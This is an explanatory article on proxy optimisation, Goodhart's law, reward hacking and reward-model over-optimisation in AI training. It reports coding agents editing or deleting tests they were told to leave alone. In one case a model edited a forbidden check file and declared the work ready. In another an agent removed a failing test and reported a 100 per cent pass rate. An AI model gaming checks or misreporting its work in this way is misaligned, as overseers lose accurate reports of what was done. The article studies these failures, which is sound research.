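# Optimisation pressure from benchmarks, reward models and engagement metrics in AI development

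## What proxy signals are and how they shape an AI model

AI developers can rarely measure what they want from a model, such as sound advice or correct code. Instead, they measure something close to it, like the share of tests a program passes, a score from a second model or a user's thumbs-up. Researchers call these substitutes proxies. Developers use proxies to train, compare and sell models, so the choice of proxy affects how the finished model behaves. Economists and social scientists encountered the same difficulty in banks, schools and police forces well before it appeared in AI.

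In coding, for example, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave language models real programming tasks but altered the tests, the short pieces of code that run a program and check its result, so that no correct program could pass. The models had instructions to leave the tests alone and to stop and report any that looked wrong. One task asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to repair a function that copies objects, and the altered test required two things to differ when they should have been the same. The model rewrote that line to require the opposite and added a comment about how Python handles classes. The comment was fair, since the test was wrong, but the model should have stopped and reported the problem instead of editing the test. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions by the research group Transluce (2026), describes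 agents that reason that they should not disable tests and then quietly disable them.

In the copying task, the *target*, meaning what the developer or user wants, was a function that works. The *proxy*, the measurable signal used in its place, was a passing test. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly training, selection or design favours whatever raises the proxy. If training rewards every pass, editing a test is one more way to earn the reward. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the score instead of doing the intended task. The same pattern occurs outside coding. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation, and scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing models) as a proxy for competence.

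### How developers build a model

A language model begins as billions of random numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the developer feeds it a very large body of text and adjusts the weights a little at a time so that it predicts each next word or word-fragment more accurately. The result is a base model, which is not yet suited to practical work, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, says a base model contains a great deal of knowledge but "can do almost nothing with it on command". Next-word prediction is already a proxy for knowledge and skill with language, since few people want it for its own sake.

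The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers written by people or existing models. Lambert, in *Lecture 2* of a course on these methods, estimates that about a million prompts are enough to prepare a model for the stages that follow. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the example answers, so it picks up whatever habits they share, good or bad.

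In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task without being given the answer, a scoring process rates each attempt, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from a *reward model*, a separate model that learns from human or AI comparisons to give each answer a single score, or from an *automatic checker*, a program that marks each attempt as passed or failed. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains how developers usually build checkers for coding. They take a past fault in a public software project and its accepted repair, reset the project to just before the repair, and collect tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. The model receives a description of the fault and works on the old version, and the hidden tests determine its reward.

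*What Broke & Why* points out that reinforcement learning cannot strengthen an attempt the model never makes. But a rare attempt can be enough to start reward hacking. If one attempt in a thousand happens to weaken a test and gets full marks, training strengthens it just as it would strengthen a real fix, and the next round will probably contain more attempts like it.

Companies usually repeat these steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, describes developers continually revising the preference data, reward models and safety policies. One model's output can also become training data for the next. Rogero recounts a case in which OpenAI built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it began to mention these creatures more often, and OpenAI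 used their output to fine-tune new models, which then did the same.

Between training and release, developers choose which version of a model to ship. The fullest description of this process by a developer is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model more prone to *sycophancy*, agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. By OpenAI's account, teams often test many small changes separately and then merge them into one candidate. The candidate answers fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat and other subjects, and OpenAI says it treats the results as a proxy for usefulness. Experienced staff also talk to it. Other tests cover its *safeguards*, limits that keep a model within safe or authorised behaviour, such as refusal rules or filters, and a bad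 enough result on these tests can block the launch. If the candidate still looks good, OpenAI runs an A/B test before release, giving two versions to different users and comparing the responses. GPT-4o went through five major updates of this kind in about a year.

### What pushes, and how fast

Each process in the table below favours whatever scores well. The timescales are rough and vary between companies.

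| Process | What it changes | Usual proxy | Timescale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient updates in training | The model's weights | Prediction error, reward score | Seconds to minutes per step, weeks per run |
| Best-of-n sampling | Which answer goes forward | Reward-model score, test results | Seconds to hours |
| A team choosing between versions | Which candidate goes forward | Benchmarks, in-house tests | Days to weeks |
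| A/B tests | Which version most users get | Thumbs-up, side-by-side preference, usage | Days to weeks |
| Buyers and investors reading league tables | What the company builds next | Benchmark rank | Months to years |

A gradient update is the basic step of training. The training program calculates which direction to move each weight to improve the score on the current batch of attempts, then moves all the weights slightly in that direction. A run repeats this many thousands of times, so a very small scoring advantage for one kind of answer can add up to a strong tendency to give that kind of answer.

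*Best-of-n sampling* generates n answers and keeps the one that scores highest on the proxy, without changing the model's weights. The optimisation pressure rises with n, because a thousand answers are much more likely than two to include one that scores well for a bad reason. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents inside search loops that work on a similar principle. One of these loops keeps whichever version of the whole program has so far done best on the visible tests. Developers can also use the winning answers as training examples, in which case the selection does change the weights.

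Proxy signals also shape models more slowly, through people's decisions. A/B tests may include *engagement metrics*, which measure use, such as conversation length, daily returns or retention. If one version scores higher on these metrics, the team has a reason to release it. Buyers who cannot try twenty models may shortlist the top few in a league table, and investors may read the same table as a sign of progress. A drop in rank therefore gives the developer a motive to choose training data and tasks that raise it, even though the drop itself does not change the model's weights.

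Researchers commonly measure the pressure that reaches a model's weights using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Before each next word, a language model assigns a probability to every possible word. KL divergence compares the trained model's probabilities with those of the original model before training, and averages the difference over text that the trained model writes. It is zero where the two models agree, and rises quickly where training has made very unlikely words more probable. If there were only two possible words, raising the probability of the first from 50 to 90 per cent would give a divergence of about 0.37 (in natural logarithms). Raising it from 1 to 50 per cent, a similar change in percentage points, would give about 1.61.

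KL divergence also serves as a brake. In training on human feedback, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, set out, the quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × KL divergence

where β is a number that the developer picks. A high β holds the model near its starting point, where the reward model's scores are more likely to be reliable, and a low β lets it go further in search of reward. The measure covers distance only. A model that has learned to solve equations and one that has learned to flatter may have moved equally far.

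### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

*Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a goal. In the early 1970s central banks increasingly tried to control inflation by setting targets for the quantity of money. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had shown the steadiest relationship with national income. Goodhart's own 1970 paper with Andrew Crockett had found what looked like quite a stable link between money, output and prices, according to *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018). By 1975 many of these links had broken down, and the breakdowns looked worst in the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year Goodhart remarked that a statistical relationship of this kind is likely to break down when policymakers start to rely on it "for control purposes".

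Goodhart calls his law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, and did not mean it as a theory, according to his first-person account, which a banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). He gives two reasons for the pattern the law describes. People whose behaviour affects the measure change what they do once something depends on the result. The authorities who set a target also want to show that they hit it, so they may ignore manipulation when they notice it. The second reason gets less attention, although it clearly applies to companies that publish their own models' scores.

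In the same decade, Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied the evaluation of social programmes, made the harsher claim that the more officials rely on a number for decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to items on the final test. Where police forces were judged by the share of crimes they solved, a burglar could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more burglaries, apparently including some he had not committed. Campbell still thought achievement tests could be valuable under normal teaching, and that the trouble began when the score became the purpose of the lessons. In AI, the Texarkana case closely resembles *contamination*, the presence of benchmark questions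 or answers in a model's training data, though contamination often happens by accident.

The most quoted version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose *'Improving ratings'* (1997) concerns the auditing of British universities. In her example, the more everyone expects an upper-second-class degree, the less it distinguishes one student from another. Her "target" is the proxy, the figure people aim at, not the thing they care about.

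Campbell made the strongest of these claims, that the outcome itself gets worse. Goodhart described a statistical relationship that fails, and Strathern described a measure that stops being informative. Both can happen without any change in the real outcome. Writers on AI often use "Goodhart's law" for all three claims. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) applies the term to a metric that people have pushed so far that further effort is useless or harmful. The harmful case is *over-optimisation*, which means pushing a proxy past the point where the target stops improving and starts to get worse. Whether and when that happens is partly a mathematical question.

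The best-known early case in a machine comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game on which OpenAI was training agents by reinforcement learning in 2016. Most players would say that the aim is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the way and does not directly reward progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes an agent that found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, scoring on average 20 per cent more than human players. The agent was quite simple, and nothing about it suggests cunning; training kept the circling because it earned points. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) later included the boat among many examples of behaviour that meets an objective as literally specified but misses its purpose.

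### Why developers keep using proxies

Training on the target itself would avoid these problems, but it is usually impossible. Wang and colleagues describe true human preferences as "expensive, noisy, and hard to observe", and say that qualities such as truthfulness and safety have no simple definition that a program could apply. A company may need a year to find out whether a piece of software was easy to maintain, while training needs a score within minutes. The volume of work is also growing beyond what people can inspect. Zhao and colleagues observe that coding agents now produce more code than any developer can review, which leaves the test suite as the main form of oversight. Gui similarly notes that reinforcement learning against tests can grow as large as it has because it needs no human judgment for each attempt.

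Optimising proxies has also produced most of the recent progress in AI. Pretraining works by reducing prediction error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites InstructGPT, a set of OpenAI models from 2022 trained with human feedback. On instruction-following tasks, people preferred their answers to those of much larger base models. Earlier work on summarising text gave a similar result. In both cases people judged the final output, so the improvement went beyond the reward model's own score, although a human rating is itself a proxy for whether the answer helped anyone. *What Broke & Why* reports that for reasoning and agent work, developers now often skip preference training and train directly on tasks that a program can check.

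Removing a proxy also has a downside. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the models, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the unaltered tasks. A model can use a visible test to work out what the program should do, and it can use the same information to find what to exploit.

A less drastic option is to keep the proxy and hold back a second one. Zhao and colleagues give a coding agent tests of single features, such as each command in a database language, and hide a second set of tests that combine those features. They subtract the hidden pass rate from the visible one and call the difference the reward hacking gap. The gap doesn't necessarily come from reward hacking, because a program whose parts fail to work together may be the result of weak engineering. Either way, the gap shows how far the visible score overstates the quality of the work.

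### Noise, gaming and pursuit

A score can mislead even when nothing has exploited it. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) includes an invented scenario in which a model writes reference solutions for a programming contest. One of the committee's checks lists nine as the correct count of "beautiful numbers" between 13 and 15. The true count is zero, and the range holds only three whole numbers, so a correct program fails the check. Better measurement fixes this kind of noise, or simple error. Someone can correct the check or add enough others that one mistake has little effect on the score.

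The model DeepSeek V4 Pro changed the nine to a zero in the committee's file, which its instructions forbade, and told the team that all the problems were ready. This was gaming even though zero was the correct number, because the solution passed a check the model had edited rather than the committee's own. In another version of the scenario, a model left the faulty check failing, explained why, and asked for the committee to correct it, so it missed that evening's deadline. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) reports a more damaging case, in which an agent removed a test it could not get to pass and then reported a pass rate of 100 per cent. Adding tests does not average out such errors, because they all raise the score.

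Neither episode settles what the model was pursuing. The racing boat had no concept of a scoring system, but a language model is trained on a great deal of text about tests, graders and benchmarks. It could come to act on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, even when this conflicts with what users or developers want, which researchers call *reward-seeking*. An edited test could result from reward-seeking or from a habit left over from training, so a transcript of the edit is weak evidence for either. A better way to distinguish them is to change what the model believes about the grader, keep the task the same, and see whether its behaviour changes. If the cause is a habit, blocking test edits during further training might remove it, but a reward-seeking model would then look for weaknesses in the new check.

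## Why optimising an imperfect measure can make the real outcome worse

Optimising an imperfect proxy harder can still improve the target, though usually by less each time. It can also undo earlier gains, or leave the target worse than it would have been with no optimisation. The outcome depends on how large the proxy's errors can get, whether those errors are related to quality, and what is lost in raising the score.

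### Four ways a proxy fails

Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy matches the goal imperfectly, so anyone who selects on the proxy also selects for the difference between the two. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team on height alone. Similarly, if a reward model scores a hundred answers, the top answer is probably good, but part of its lead probably comes from random error in the scores.

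In *extremal* Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal over an ordinary range but not outside it. Wang and colleagues describe how strong optimisation moves a language model towards kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data, and how surface features such as an authoritative tone can dominate the scores of those answers.

In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores. Selecting on that score produces longer answers that are no better.

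In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone with different aims games the proxy. The same 2022 paper describes this as unlikely for its own models, which were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and warns that the trends it measured might break down for models that can. The coding models that rewrote tests in Zhong and colleagues' experiments come closer, although a model that edits a test out of habit is not really an adversary.

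A developer can partly correct for regressional error by discounting high scores, and *Embedded Agency* treats it as the easiest of the four types of failure to overcome. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate, because a proxy may work well in every test until the optimiser reaches cases where the proxy no longer tracks the real outcome.

### Keeping the best of n

Best-of-n sampling shows regressional Goodhart in its simplest form. Suppose a model writes n answers to a question. Their true quality follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. The scorer's error follows the same curve and has nothing to do with quality, so

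proxy score = true quality + error

and a program keeps the answer with the highest score.

The winner's expected score is about 2.2 with 10 answers, 3.5 with 100 and 5.4 with 10,000. Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes half of the winner's score on average, and the expected true quality is about 1.1, 1.8 and 2.7 respectively. Each extra answer adds rapidly less, as going from 10 answers to 100 raises true quality by about 0.7, and going from 100 to 10,000 raises it by just under 1.

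Generating more answers still never makes the expected result worse, even with a much noisier scorer. If the error had a standard deviation of 3, only a tenth of the winning score would reflect quality, but the best of 10,000 answers would still have an expected quality of about 1.2. A developer who knows the size of the error can scale the winning score down to get a fair estimate of quality, but scaling every score down doesn't change which answer wins.

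### Errors with heavy tails

The result changes if the scorer occasionally makes very large errors. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the value rises. The table compares normally distributed errors with errors from Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but has a heavy tail.

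| Answers (n) | Winner's score, normal error | Winner's true quality, normal error | Winner's score, heavy-tailed error | Winner's true quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 6.6 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 30 | 0.2 |

With the heavy-tailed error, the winner's true quality peaks at about 0.9 with around 30 answers. It then falls towards 0, the average for an answer picked at random, while the winning score keeps rising. The t distribution also has a larger standard deviation, about 1.7, but that does not cause this fall, because a normal error with the same standard deviation would give winners with a true quality of about 0.8, 1.3 and 1.9.

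The tail matters because it affects how much of a high score comes from error. An answer could score 20 with an error of 20 and an average quality of 0, or with an error of 17 and a quality of 3. Under the t distribution, an error of 17 is only about twice as likely as an error of 20, but a quality of 3 is about 90 times less likely than a quality of 0, so nearly all of the score is error. Under the normal curve, huge errors are so rare that a very high score almost always needs a good answer as well as a lucky error.

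Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version for errors that are independent of quality. If the error's tail is heavy enough compared with quality's, the expected quality of answers scoring above a threshold returns to the average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) draws a similar distinction. It finds only a very weak form of Goodhart's law when the error is normally distributed, but a strong form when the error follows a power law and has a heavier tail than the goal. In the strong form, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores.

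### Why a KL penalty may not help

A KL penalty holds a trained model close to the original. Kwa and colleagues proved that this may not keep such errors out when they are heavy-tailed, because a model can get a very high average reward from a tiny change in behaviour.

Suppose the rewards of the original model's answers follow the t distribution above. About one answer in 900 million then scores over 1,000, and these answers score about 1,500 on average. If training raises their share to one in 1,000 and leaves the rest alone, the average reward rises by about 1.5, with a KL divergence of only about 0.013. Raising the share of answers that score over a million to one in a million adds the same 1.5, with a KL divergence of about 0.00003. The extra reward comes almost entirely from error, so true quality barely changes. This does not work with a light tail, because extreme answers are so rare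 in the original model that raising their share requires a large KL divergence.

The proof shows that such policies (rules for choosing actions, such as a trained model) exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow large, in which case true quality might still improve. They also tested two open reward models. The smaller model's rewards on random text appeared roughly normally distributed, as did the larger model's on text from a chat model. On random text, the larger model's rewards had heavier tails than a normal distribution, but the evidence on whether they were truly heavy-tailed was ambiguous. They then searched for inputs that the larger model rewarded unusually highly. Using the highest-scoring one in 1 per cent of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, with a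 KL divergence of more than 13. The tests therefore found little sign of heavy tails in these reward models, although the search covered only a small part of the possible inputs.

A developer can also rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but the cap may distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues note, for example, that a stock-trading agent with a capped reward would have no reason to take account of huge gains or losses.

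The favourable result requires the scorer's errors to be independent of quality as well as light-tailed. Suppose the scorer makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on answers of middling quality, between −1 and 1, and no errors on any others. Its errors average zero at every level of quality and have light tails. But when the highest-scoring answer is chosen from a large enough sample, its quality is almost always below 1, because only middling answers can score far above their true quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this general kind of dependence explains why experiments with light-tailed reward models still show over-optimisation. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) sets out to formalise the law without assuming independence.

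Weakening the KL penalty makes any error in the reward model more harmful. At the optimum of the penalised objective, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. An answer that the reward model overrates by one point gets an extra factor of about 2.7 when β is 1, and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that the gap between training on a proxy and training on a perfect reward grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/β. Combining several reward models shrinks this gap if their errors are unbiased and differ from one another, but any error they share remains.

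### When the proxy leaves something out

In the worked example with heavy tails, the winning answer ends up no better or worse than a random one. For optimisation to leave people worse off than before, pursuing the proxy generally has to use up something they value.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all rise together. In the paper's example, the designers of a recommender system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of these four attributes. To represent users' limited attention, the sum of their squares is capped at 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement quality.

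Suppose the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total value of 16. Raising the proxy at first increases total value, which peaks at 20 when all four are at 5. The proxy can still be raised by shifting attention away from diversity and well-being, which it does not measure. It peaks when revenue and engagement are both about 7.1 and the other two are 0. Total value is then about 14.1, lower than at the start, and the proxy does not show when the decline began.

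Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, optimising any proxy that omits something people value eventually makes the real outcome worse. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each attribute brings diminishing returns or gets steadily harder to raise. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough for its loss to outweigh the gains. Third, the machine must keep optimising a fixed proxy as far as it can. Total value then eventually drops below any chosen level, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough.

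They also describe two remedies. The first is for the machine to hold the omitted attributes constant. If the proxy otherwise weighs attributes as the person does, optimising it can then only improve total value. The second is for the person to keep changing the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the time. This guarantees improvement if the machine wastes no resources and moves slowly enough between updates. Combining the two leads to the best possible outcome in the model, but holding a large and unknown set of attributes constant is very difficult in practice.

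### Why a fully safe proxy is so rare

A proxy that leaves something out is sometimes harmless to optimise. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy *unhackable*, and so safe to optimise in any way, if switching from one policy to another can never raise the proxy's expected value while lowering the expected value of the true reward.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must either always or never clean each room. It becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random whether to clean a room. Cleaning only the attic, 60 per cent of the time, scores 0.6 on both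 the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the bedroom half the time scores 0.5 on the proxy but 1.5 on the true reward.

The same problem arises much more generally, because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. Each reward function therefore corresponds to a fixed direction in the space of these frequencies. Unless two reward functions have the same direction, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the available policies include every small variation on some policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it gives every policy the same score, which makes it useless, or ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does. Considering only policies that do well on the proxy doesn't remove the problem. The proof's condition nearly holds for language models,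 because they choose words by probability and training can change these probabilities by very small amounts.

A useful unhackable proxy exists for a finite list of policies if their frequencies do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added this condition to correct the original statement of the result.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. A dishwashing reward counts as hackable if some policy would solve climate change but leave the dishes dirty, even though a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident. A hackable proxy may therefore never cause trouble in practice. But the proof shows that developers cannot rely on the proxy alone for safety, and need to limit either how strongly they optimise it or which policies the optimiser can reach.

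### The geometry of stopping early

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same geometry to explain why the true reward often rises before it falls. The possible policies form a many-sided solid, and training on a proxy moves the policy through it in the proxy's direction. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, this movement improves both at first. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid, where some action is already as frequent or as rare as it can be, and has to continue along that face. The new direction still raises the proxy, but it may lower the true reward. Each further face forces another turn, so this risk grows with optimisation pressure.

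In experiments in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, with randomly generated pairs of rewards, the true reward rose and then fell 19.3 per cent of the time. Most pairs showed no such drop, even though nearly all would count as hackable under the strict definition.

The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose a developer knows that the true reward lies within 30 degrees of the proxy. Any step less than 60 degrees from the proxy must then improve the true reward, but a step at a wider angle might not. The developer should therefore stop once the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below half its maximum (half is the sine of 30 degrees). In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop in the true reward, but it also stopped many runs that would have kept improving. On average it lost 10 to 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. If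 the true angle is larger than the developer believes, the rule may give no protection.

### Proxies that remain useful

Developers usually pick a proxy because it works on ordinary behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore requires a proxy to correlate positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that a base policy produces. It defines reward hacking as optimising the proxy and ending up with a lower true reward than the base policy had. In one of the paper's simulations, a few self-driving cars influence the flow of traffic, and the proxy is average speed. Among human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. The optimised cars block the on-ramps, which lets traffic on the motorway move faster while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

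Their main theorem sets a minimum for the change in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's situations and actions have moved from the base policy's. If r is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by 1 standard deviation, a divergence of 1.5 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.33. With a divergence of 4, the minimum is below zero, so the theorem does not guarantee any improvement.

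Chi-squared divergence grows much faster than KL divergence when a policy makes very rare behaviour more common. In the heavy-tailed example, raising the share of answers that score over 1,000 produced a KL divergence of only 0.013, but the chi-squared divergence would be about 900.

The choice of what to penalise can matter more than the choice of divergence. In a simulation of insulin dosing, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin, and optimising it without a penalty cut the true reward from the base policy's −72,600 to −599,000. A KL penalty on individual doses gave about −73,400, no better than the base policy, because small changes in each dose added up to dangerous glucose levels. Penalising changes in the situations the policy reached gave −58,400 with KL divergence and −54,700 with chi-squared. Penalising changes in the combinations of situation and dose gave better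 results, −48,900 with KL and −47,600 with chi-squared. Training on the true reward gave −43,400.

For a chatbot that gives one answer at a time, penalising actions is equivalent to penalising situations. The chatbot test used a larger reward model as the "true" reward, and the base model scored 16.37 on it. Optimising without a penalty reduced this score to 9.16, while a KL penalty gave 16.81 and a chi-squared penalty 16.94, so having a penalty mattered far more than its exact form. Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimisation could exploit the larger reward model as well. An agent that takes many steps is more like the insulin example, and a penalty on its individual actions may not account for the situations they lead to.

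Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further by training a policy for the worst case among all rewards that have the assumed correlation with the proxy. Their guarantee is slightly tighter, with a minimum gain of 0.38 instead of 0.33 in the example above. Across five environments, their policies did better in the worst case than those of Laidlaw and colleagues. Neither guarantee covers behaviour that the base policy never produces, because a correlation measured on the base policy gives no information about it.

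### Which assumptions real training meets

The least realistic assumption is probably that error is independent of quality. If the people or AI models whose judgments train a reward model prefer long or confident answers, the reward model will score those answers too highly. The optimistic results for light-tailed error therefore apply to a more favourable case than most developers face.

Heavy tails are less of a concern for a checker that only passes or fails an attempt, since no attempt can score more than a pass. The share of passes that are false matters more. Suppose an agent solves a task properly in 5 per cent of attempts and passes by editing a test in 1 per cent. One pass in six is then false, and generating more attempts does not change this share. If the agent solves a much harder task in only 0.01 per cent of attempts but still passes by editing a test in 1 per cent, about 99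 per cent of passes are false. A checker that works well on easy tasks may therefore be nearly useless on hard ones, even if the agent cheats no more often.

The omitted-attribute theorem partly fits real training. Tests and ratings always leave something out, and an agent must do everything within limited time and a limited number of words. However, developers stop optimising a proxy to look at the results and revise the score, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend. This works better for losses that show up quickly than for losses that take longer to appear, such as code that proves hard to maintain.

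The protective results depend on numbers that developers rarely have, such as the correlation between proxy and target or the angle between them. A company can estimate the correlation by asking experts to judge a sample of the base model's answers, but the guarantee holds only if the estimate uses the target itself, and expert ratings are another proxy. Coverage also protects less than it appears to. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a language model normally gives every possible string of text some probability. The theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues then formally applies, but for a string that the base model would almost never write, the penalty is so large that the guarantee is worthless.

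### The proxy compression hypothesis

Wang and colleagues offer a more general explanation, the proxy compression hypothesis, which attributes reward hacking to three forces. *Compression* reduces a complex goal to a simple score, so very different answers, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can get the same score. *Amplification* is the pressure of training, which makes answers that exploit these blind spots more common. *Co-adaptation* happens when the model and its evaluator change in response to each other and end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. Wang and colleagues also rank exploits by what the model takes advantage of, starting with surface features such as length, then faked reasoning, then weaknesses of the evaluator, and finally the tests and tools themselves.

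Compressing quality into a single number does not by itself make a score exploitable. Wahi notes that a single number can rank answers perfectly for a given task, and that a scorer that adds the same bonus to every answer still picks the best one, even though every score is wrong. It also matters which answers the scorer overrates. In one of Wahi's calculations, a model can give only five answers, each with a known probability and true quality. When the scorer overrates two rare, poor answers, increasing n in best-of-n sampling first raises true quality from 0.31 to about 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10. When the scorer overrates a poor answer that is already common, true quality falls from the start.

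Wahi also shows that the same failure can occur without changing a model's weights. In a production system, a revised prompt raised the rate at which an AI judge approved the model's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, mainly by copying the judge's favoured vocabulary. The model's precision in identifying defects did not change.

The hypothesis is more useful for organising known results than for making new predictions. Compression covers much of what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe as omitted attributes, and amplification resembles extremal Goodhart. As Wang and colleagues state it, the hypothesis does not specify how much compression a proxy can tolerate or at what point the target should begin to fall. It suggests that hacking should get worse as models become more capable, but Wahi's calculations show that this depends on which errors a model can reach. Its most distinctive claim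 is that a model that learns to exploit one evaluator may acquire a general strategy of exploiting evaluators. Researchers can test this by rewarding a model for one kind of shortcut and checking whether it behaves worse on unrelated tasks.

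## Reward models trained on human preferences

Researchers have measured over-optimisation most carefully in reward models. Developers rely on these models where no program can check an answer, for example when a chatbot summarises an article or gives advice. The usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three steps, and each loses some information about what people want.

### From comparisons to a single score

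The developer first collects comparisons, in which a model that has had supervised fine-tuning writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. The label records the choice but not the reason, and a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. People can also judge only what they see. In an early OpenAI experiment, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball.

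The second step turns the comparisons into a score. Developers usually assume the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952:

probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

In this formula x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, and r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the difference between the scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to maximise the probability the formula assigns to the choices people made.

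The formula puts every answer on one scale. If half the raters want a short answer and half want a detailed one, the best fit gives both answers the same score, which matches neither group's preference. The scores are also relative. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves the predictions unchanged. A score of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another therefore doesn't show which answer is better.

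In the third step, the developer trains the language model to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model it started as, and E is the average over prompts and the answers that π writes. The second term is the KL penalty described earlier. The weakness of this step is that the reward model learned from the starting model's answers but now has to score answers from a model that keeps changing. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), the original answers mostly earn low scores, so the reward model can become unreliable at the high end, which is where training pushes.

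The procedure works well despite these losses. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) recounts that, in the InstructGPT comparison mentioned earlier, people preferred a model with 1.3 billion weights to one with 175 billion. A developer who gave up reward models would lose gains of this size, so the practical problem is how far to optimise against them.

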